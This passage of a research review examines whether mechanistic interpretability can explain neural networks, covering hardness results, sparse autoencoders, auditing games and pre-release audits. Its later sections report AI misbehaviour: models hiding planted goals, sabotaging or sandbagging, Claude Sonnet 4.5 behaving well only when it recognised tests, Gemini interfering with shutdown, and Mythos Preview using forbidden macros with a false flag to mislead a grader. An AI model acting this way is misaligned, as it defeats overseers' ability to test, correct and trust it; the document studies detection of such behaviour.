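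The history of training neural networks shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can classify a given set of examples perfectly. Developers now train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that the theorem never implied that every practical case is hard. Developers also avoid the exact problem by using far more units than the minimum and accepting some errors. Interpretability researchers could similarly accept a circuit that is larger than necessary or that matches the network only approximately. Adolfi and colleagues leave it to future work whether tolerating small differences in output makes the search for circuits easier.

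The comparison is limited because a trained network is useful if it does well on most inputs, while a safety guarantee also has to cover rare cases, including any that developers create by training a model against their tools.

Results from small networks give some support to the optimists. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits in image classifiers and proved that each circuit's output stays close to the full network's throughout a small region around its test images. To prove this, they fed the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, and used a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output. They compared this with the usual method, which tests the circuit only on sample images.

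On handwritten digits, the usual method took 0.31 seconds and found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19% of these circuits held throughout the region. The verified circuits all held and were only slightly larger, at about 16 neurons, but each took about ten minutes to find, about 2,000 times as long.

Hadad and colleagues tried to get closer to the smallest possible circuit by converting the search into a classic NP-complete problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues also see promise in such solvers, at least for questions about a single input. But Hadad and colleagues' proofs cover only small regions around known images, and they acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

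A sound pessimistic forecast would need a hardness result that covers both the networks produced by ordinary training and the looser circuits researchers would accept. An optimist would have to identify the structure that makes trained networks easier to interpret and show that it persists as they grow. Adolfi and colleagues allow that such structure could exist but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, since poor methods would produce the same failures even if the structure existed.

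### A network with two explanations

A search can also find several answers. The function XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network below computes it with four hidden neurons, each giving 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 if the total in the last row is above 0.5.

| Neuron | Condition | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
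| a | At least one input is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | Both inputs are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | Only the first input is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | Only the second input is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | a − b + c + d | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If a researcher sets neurons c and d to zero, a and b still compute XOR as "at least one, but not both". If the researcher sets a and b to zero instead, c and d compute it as "only the first, or only the second". Both circuits are correct, each needs both of its neurons, and they share no neurons.

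Even a single circuit can have several interpretations. For example, neurons a and b could represent two separate facts about the inputs, or together they could represent how many inputs are 1. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that an interpretation depends on the level of detail a researcher chooses, so it cannot be unique.

Someone who only wants to predict the output can use either circuit, because both give the same answer on all four inputs. But an engineer who wants to disable XOR has to know about both circuits to edit the network reliably. An engineer who knows only the first might delete a and b, and the network would still compute XOR. Deleting b alone does break it, because nothing then cancels a when both inputs are 1.

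Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens in trained networks, using ones small enough to list every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), they found that several circuits generally reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit allowed several interpretations.

A demonstration in Cammarata's essay prompted Yavuz to look for the same effect in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons from a larger model, the model's answer to a riddle changed from "Scar" to "Simba", the film's main character. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that removing a different group wouldn't change the answer in the same way.

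Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each of about ten similar riddles per model and replaced their activity with the activity from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This made the model favour the simpler question's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between sure and unsure after seeing some of the data. The groups also worked on rephrased versions of the same riddle but had much weaker effects on other riddles.

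More experiments can eliminate some competing explanations. In a quiz about capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons that reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% when set to zero, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. These neurons seem to provide a nearly constant signal that the model needs whatever the question, rather than facts about the city, because replacing their activity with activity from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing.

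*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that, in general, a set of explanations fits the evidence equally well, and narrowing that set typically takes several kinds of intervention. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions behind causal claims, notes that researchers who swap activity between runs usually assume that their circuit includes every causal pathway. That assumption is false for the XOR network.

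### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its activity from one run into the other. If that activity represents a variable in the algorithm, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if someone changed that variable in the same way. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so the researcher first applies an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activity into a new set of variables.

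Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes trivial if the map can be anything at all. In their terms, any algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of any network, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer;
- in every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output;
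- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task correctly.

"Input-restricted" means that the researcher copies in only activity that real inputs can produce, and "distributed" means that the variables can be spread over many neurons. The theorem works because every input produces distinct activity in every layer. A complicated enough map can identify the input from this activity, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activity to produce that output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

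The experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues found maps that matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy. But accuracy was low on test sentences with names that had not been used to fit the map. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activity, came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

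Limiting researchers to simple maps is an incomplete remedy. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how even a linear map can create a false explanation. For example, a model might choose "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, and also have a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. The neuron's value might be −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", while the model's number signal is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A researcher could then test a diagonal direction that mixes the two signals equally.

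Copying activity along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds half the difference in gender to the number signal. This raises the signal from −1 to 1, and the model writes "the man are". The test suggests that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it. Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the test is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

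*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies to the 2025 theorem. It accepts that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that every such match explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child might be able to judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the same way when the pictures show shapes and faces. If the proposed explanation is that the child has learned a general method, the child should also succeed with arrows. If the child fails, that explanation was too broad. The random language models failed a test of this kind when the names changed.

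The theorem therefore rules out one way of certifying an explanation, but it does not settle whether useful explanations exist. It would support a pessimistic forecast if rival explanations kept passing when researchers used only simple maps and tested on new kinds of input. Those explanations would also have to differ on something that matters, such as whether a model is being deceptive or how it would respond to an edit.

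### Heuristic explanations and AlgZoo

ARC is developing heuristic explanations, which are less demanding than proofs. To prove that a model is 95% accurate, a researcher would have to account for all its possible inputs. For a heuristic explanation, which ARC now prefers to call a mechanistic estimate, the researcher only has to deduce a figure from the model's structure, and the figure may be wrong. If a model has to choose one of ten positions, for example, a very crude estimate of its accuracy is 10%. Better estimates take more of the weights into account.

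ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The practical way is to compare their error with that of random sampling, using the same amount of computation. If a model's true accuracy is p, testing it on N random inputs gives an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. At 95.3% accuracy, 10,000 samples typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value, which is hard to beat. ARC conjectures that some method of estimating from structure can always at least match sampling, given suitable advice about the model.

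Sampling is much worse at measuring the rare failures that ARC hopes to predict, because a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will almost certainly not appear in 10,000 samples.

ARC applies its strict standard for full understanding through the other test, surprise accounting, which counts coincidences in bits. A yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way adds one bit. ARC's explanation of its 10-parameter model, which picks out the smaller of two numbers, required 14 such facts about the weights and another 4 about separate regions of input. In two further regions, a pair of coefficients had to agree to within about one part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per region. The total is 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about that much selection to produce the model. The explanation also predicts the error rate, about 1 in 13,000, with a handful of calculations,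 while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. They include the 432-parameter model that ARC could not fully explain, which is 95.3% accurate. ARC could describe 5 of its 16 neurons fairly simply, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. The errors in ARC's approximate descriptions grew as the analysis reached more complex neurons. ARC also built a network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained model's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one, so it still did not know which algorithm the trained model uses.

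Unlike a theorem, this failure doesn't establish an intrinsic limit. ARC says researchers have invested too little in fully understanding slightly complex models, so more work might solve the problem. But the failure shows that size is not the only obstacle, since the model's weights would fit on a page or two. Language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, and ARC regards understanding these small models as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones. For most of the larger models in the collection, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match the accuracy of sampling.

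ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", because people would not have to understand its estimates. The explanations can therefore be longer than people could follow, but finding them might still be difficult. ARC's conjecture assumes that the method is given suitable advice about the model, and that advice could be very hard to find. According to Winer, ARC plans to track a model's structure as it forms during training, which might make it unnecessary to search for that structure afterwards.

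## What controlled experiments have shown

The theorems leave open how hard trained networks are to explain in practice. Experiments can help settle this if researchers can check an explanation against something, such as an answer they planted or a simple rival method that does the same job.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They reasoned that if an SAE finds the concepts a model really uses, a classifier built from a few of its features should also work on unfamiliar requests, because using so few features makes it harder to learn coincidental patterns in the training examples. They compared this classifier with a linear probe on the model's raw activations.

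Both methods learned from about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and were then tested on 3,850 requests from other collections. Some contained a harmful request inside a new kind of jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

A linear probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one in about 99.9% of pairs. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they did well on new requests similar to the training examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds of requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

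Part of the problem was reconstruction error. The team trained one linear probe on the original activity and another on the SAE's reconstruction of it. On familiar requests, the reconstruction probe scored only about 0.002 lower, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar requests, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower, ranking about one pair in twenty wrongly instead of one in a thousand. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harm, and a test on familiar requests would hardly have revealed the loss.

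The linear probe found the information easily, so this failure doesn't point to an intrinsic limit on detection. What limits SAEs is less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts, which better training could fix. But "harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it.

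Other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on a wide variety of datasets. SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from Farrell and colleagues on unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model) and from Wu and colleagues on steering. They mention some more encouraging work on unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images.

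### Features that look right

An SAE's features could make poor classifiers and still be the model's true features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data made from features they had chosen. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the chosen features, although these SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

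An SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the true features. If the true features are "red", "blue", "car" and "house", an SAE could instead learn "red car", "blue car", "red house" and "blue house". Training that rewards sparsity would favour these combined features, because they rebuild every example perfectly with one active entry instead of two.

Researchers often check SAE features by asking a language model to describe each one and then testing the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this check on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of similar overall size, then trained SAEs on both the normal and the random networks. For 100 features sampled from each SAE,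 a language model read texts that activated the feature, wrote a description, and used it to judge which marked words in other texts had activated the feature.

Random networks scored lower than trained ones in the smallest model, but the scores overlapped in the largest, so the check became less informative as the models grew. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each word of the input with fresh random noise. This suggests that the features partly reflect structure in the text. For example, a random network still responds to the word "Paris" in a distinctive way, so an SAE can find an easily described "Paris" feature in a network that has learned nothing about Paris.

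Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained networks depended less on any single word, while those in random networks still depended on one or a few. This difference, which the scores did not reflect, is what one would expect if the trained networks were building more abstract concepts. SAEs therefore seem to find some learned structure in trained networks, but a high average score doesn't measure how much.

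### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs have done better at discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this reconciles the mixed results, because SAEs may be weak at acting on concepts researchers can already name but strong at revealing ones nobody had thought of.

Smith and colleagues had one success with SAEs during their otherwise disappointing project. An SAE feature for question marks separated their harmless training requests from the harmful ones very well, because only the harmless requests contained questions. They removed this and other accidental cues before the main test. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so comparing its results with those of the SAEs somewhat understates what SAEs contributed.

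The advantage of SAEs over simpler tools is less clear. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset faults without using SAEs, for instance by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. A fair test of discovery would have to give people with and without SAEs the same time to find the same unknown problem, as auditing games roughly do.

### A better baseline from the model's own neurons

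SAEs became popular partly because researchers believed that a network's own neurons were too tangled to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University found that earlier comparisons with SAEs had put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. Each layer computes its neurons' activities and then mixes them to produce the layer's output. Earlier studies used this mixed output as their baseline, whereas the new study used the activities before mixing.

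The main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Let m be how strongly the model favours the right verb over the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activity, and ∅ is the model with everything frozen. If these three give m = 5, 4 and 1, for example, the circuit has a faithfulness of 3/4. A second measure, completeness, checks how much of the ability survives when researchers freeze the circuit and leave the rest running. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

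Measuring neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons then scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Neurons had therefore done worse because of the methods used, and researchers fixed this without a new theory of how networks store concepts. The paper appeared about nine months before Cammarata's essay.

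Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They could interpret the circuit because Transluce had automatically generated descriptions of the model's neurons in 2024. A language model proposed 20 descriptions for each neuron, and the system kept the one that best helped another model predict when the neuron would be active.

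The circuit had 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

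This is good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas. It is weaker evidence that the researchers understand the whole computation, since they interpreted fewer than a tenth of the neurons and chose those because their descriptions made sense. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the grammar task, keeping a little over 80% of the performance required about 100,000 connections between neurons.

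Working with the model's own neurons also avoids reconstruction error. The main alternative for tracing circuits is the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates a model's neuron layers with a larger set of sparse features. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that its best transcoder reached only 59% token accuracy, in line with earlier work. A circuit traced through such a transcoder may explain the transcoder better than it explains the model.

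### Networks trained to be sparse

Gao and colleagues changed the network instead of the interpretability tool. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each block to zero. They started with a dense network and kept fewer weights as training went on. Having few nonzero weights discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

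The researchers measured circuit size by looking for the smallest set of parts that could still do each of 20 tasks. Each task has two possible answers, and the performance target corresponds to giving the right one a probability of about 86%. The 16-fold difference in size between dense and sparse circuits comes from this measurement.

The 16-fold figure is more reliable than Gao's later comparison with the 2022 name-choosing circuit in GPT-2, which has more than 1,500 channels, because it compares the same tasks in models of equal quality. The two studies in the later comparison used different models, tasks and methods.

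*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* bases its finding about single weights partly on a similar comparison, between a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories.

The circuits become harder to separate from the rest of the network as the tasks get harder. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The simplified bracket-counting circuit uses 4 connections, but its channels have 283. The parts left out of the simplified version have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose those circuits because they looked simple.

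The main obstacle to using the method on large models is computing power. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense one of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

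Better training methods could make these sparse networks somewhat more efficient, because many of their neurons currently end up doing nothing. But Gao and colleagues think fundamental constraints will probably always keep them less efficient than dense networks. Researchers could still save computing power by training a sparse counterpart that covers only one important kind of behaviour in a large dense model, such as deception.

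### Why the strictest tests still give zero

Freezing everything outside a circuit shows that the circuit is enough for the task, but it doesn't test the researchers' explanation of what happens inside the circuit. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activity between inputs.

In the quotation-mark example, suppose the explanation is that one signal records only whether the opening mark was single or double. Causal scrubbing would replace that signal with its value from an unrelated text that has the same kind of mark. If the explanation is right, the model should still close the string correctly. If the signal also carries other information, such as the string's length, the swap may disrupt the model even though the circuit passed the freezing test. A full version of the test makes swaps like this throughout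 the network at once.

Researchers can score the result as the share of its performance that the model keeps, much like faithfulness. A score of zero means that the model does no better with the substituted activity than with that activity removed. An explanation can score very low even if each of its parts is nearly right. If it has 20 steps in a row and each preserves 90% of the performance, only about 12% remains at the end. Gao's report that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests is therefore strong evidence that nobody has a complete explanation, but much weaker evidence about whether the partial explanations are useful.

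### Games with a planted secret

In an auditing game, researchers search for a goal that others have hidden in a model. Google DeepMind uses this as its example of a proxy task. The best-known game comes from Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They first trained a model on false documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

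*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams uncovered the hidden goal. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. The teams' results are therefore not a clean measure of how much interpretability helped.

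People can't play the same game twice, so researchers now use AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

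The two tools may have served much the same function. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the false documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder, replaces the SAE's list of features with ordinary text. One language model describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and another reconstructs the activity from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Agents with this tool found the hidden goal without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs trained on general data did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that linked them.

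This is one of the clearest results in favour of reading a model's internals, but it has limitations. The tool started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights already contained traces of the false documents, which gave it some help. It stopped revealing the goal when the researchers applied it to a later layer. It also makes up details, so its users look for themes that recur across several descriptions. When agents could search only the early training data that contained the documents, searching was enough and the tool added nothing.

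### Many games instead of one

Success in a single game may depend on how its designers planted the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted the behaviour by training the model on either examples of it or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

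| Tool the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it in many ways | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

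The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Five interpretability tools that do use the internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on average.

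The tools had some successes that don't show in the averages. In one easy model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. But two of the helpers raised this to 15, and another interpretability tool raised it to 14. In a different model, which cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features related to programming problems, yet the agent kept asking generic questions. Some of the failures therefore came from how the agent used the evidence, and a more capable agent or a better way of presenting the evidence might fix them.

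How researchers plant a behaviour also changes how easy it is to find. Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Szablewski and colleagues also conclude in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology". A tool's score in one game is therefore poor evidence of how well it would find a problem that arose by itself.

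Less deceptive models are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an AI agent five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly. The auditors identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. At the other extreme, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which models that deliberately did badly on tests could not be detected from their outputs alone. Tools that examine a model's internals may therefore help with exactly the models that try hardest to hide something.

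### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help to explain behaviour that arose naturally. An AI agent looked through a model's answers to real users' prompts for anything surprising, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

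These experiments supplied questions with known answers. A second agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. The edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points when the right answer was yes, and by at most 15 points when it was no.

The agent did no better with an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity) than by just reading the conversation. This held for two models under study and for agents from three companies. Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools, but this made no difference.

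The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the relevant part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This may explain why the same tools do well in games, where a planted secret often shows up as something out of place, such as a hidden word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters.

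Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had helped to explain a model's behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. A tool can therefore lead people to a correct explanation while adding little to what a capable reader would have guessed without it.

They offer two main explanations for the null result. The causal relationship may be present in the activity but missed by current tools, in which case better tools could find it. Or a record of activity may be inherently incomplete as evidence about causes, in which case researchers would need to examine weights or circuits. That would be an intrinsic limit on methods that read activity, but not on interpretability as a whole.

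The test excluded tools that change the model's activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Some of the results may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Developers most need interpretability where they can't check the answer by editing a prompt, for instance when they suspect that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Failure on the easier questions makes success in those cases less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

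### A plateau or slow progress

The evidence on whether more effort helps varies by method. Progress seems closest to leveling off for SAEs used as detectors. Smith and colleagues tried several ways of adapting their SAEs to conversations and found little difference among them. None matched the linear probe.

Natural language autoencoders look more like slow progress. The share of variation they reconstruct rises from about 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of training to 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount, so each equal gain takes more steps than the last. Sparse models also improve with size, but researchers have shown this only for models far smaller than those in commercial use.

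A plateau shows what one approach can do, but it can't rule out a large improvement from another. For years, neurons looked like a poor basis for circuits, and a forecaster extending that record would have expected little from them. Then Transluce measured neurons at a different point in the model and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

None of these experiments applies one strict test to models of many sizes while also varying research effort. The check on descriptions of SAE features comes closest, but Heap and colleagues found that in large models it gives trained and random networks nearly the same scores. Rising scores could therefore come from model size alone.

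The failures are also weak evidence of an intrinsic limit, because most new methods fail whether or not a problem is soluble. Suppose a method would fail 95% of the time if networks could not be understood, and 80% of the time if they could but the right method was still missing. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so one failure raises a forecaster's confidence in an intrinsic limit from 50% to about 54%. Five independent failures would raise it to about 70%. But the failures of SAE probes, steering and unlearning are not independent, since they could all come from the same faults in SAEs. Smith and colleagues write that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

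A method's failure is more informative when the experimenters know there was something to find. The linear probe showed that Gemma's activity contained information about harmful intent, and Korznikov and colleagues had put the features into their synthetic data themselves. In both cases the SAE missed something that existed, so its failure is not evidence that networks lack understandable structure. The null result on natural behaviour is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well even a perfect method for reading the model's activity could have done.

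## What interpretability has done for frontier models

In an auditing game, researchers can check a finding against the behavior they planted in the model. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has no planted behavior to check against, so investigators have to confirm their findings another way. To justify using a tool that examines the model's internals, they also have to show that they would have missed the finding if they had only read its outputs.

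### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its tests

Anthropic measures how often its models misbehave in staged situations. The rate fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 because the model recognised the situations as tests. Nanda opens *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, with this case. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the transcripts could not show how it would have behaved without that suspicion.

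Anthropic's researchers answered that question with a steering vector made from two prompts, only one of which suggested a test. When they subtracted the vector during the staged situations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Subtracting a vector can affect more than the model's suspicion, so the steered model differs somewhat from the one customers use. The 8% is therefore a rough estimate of how the model would act in situations it believed were real, but it was still a strong reason not to trust the 0%.

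The researchers also tried methods based on SAEs, but a vector from a single contrasting pair of prompts worked just as well. They needed only one direction in the model's activity, not a circuit or a list of features. The case is good evidence for pragmatic interpretability, but it is almost no help in judging whether anyone could reverse-engineer Sonnet 4.5.

### Gemini and the shutdown test

In one case, Google DeepMind's team found that it did not need internal tools to explain a model's behavior. In a test, Gemini sometimes interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut it down before it had finished its tasks, which could be a sign of a drive for self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its assigned work. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model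 stopped resisting.

A clearer instruction in the prompt completely stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, which would have been less likely if Gemini had been protecting itself. This result is better evidence than the chain of thought, which may leave out the real cause of a decision. The experiment explains Gemini's behaviour only in this test, and a model could still resist shutdown for another reason elsewhere.

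Researchers could try a similar outside method on a model like Sonnet 4.5 by making the tests more realistic. But if the model then stopped mentioning tests, they would not know whether it still recognised them.

### Natural language autoencoders in real audits

Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into written descriptions, to audit models before release. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described several findings from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from Claude Mythos Preview.

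Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The outputs alone didn't show what prompted the switch. In the Russian case, the user mentioned vodka, but even before that, the descriptions showed the model treating the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five conversations, each involving a different language, the right language appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, and other languages hardly ever appeared.

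The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is the best-supported of their cases because the training data confirms the explanation independently of the tool. But a capable reader might have made the same guess from the outputs, as in the four published cases that Karvonen and colleagues re-examined.

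In another case, testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which raised the question of deception. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and references to deception appeared only when it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

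They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an answer. The graph showed that the model's own earlier result contributed more than the tool's. That confirms where the number came from, but the conclusion that the model had no plan to deceive still depends on certain words not appearing in the descriptions.

In the Mythos Preview case, the instructions for a coding task prohibited macros, a kind of shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Anyone reading the code could see that the label was false. The descriptions added a motive that the model never wrote down, since they referred to a grader and presented the label as a way to mislead it.

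Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for the same sort of reasoning in an artificial setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edit into a steering vector and added it to the model's activity. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, so the descriptions had captured something that affected the model's choice. The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

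### Suspicions the model does not write down

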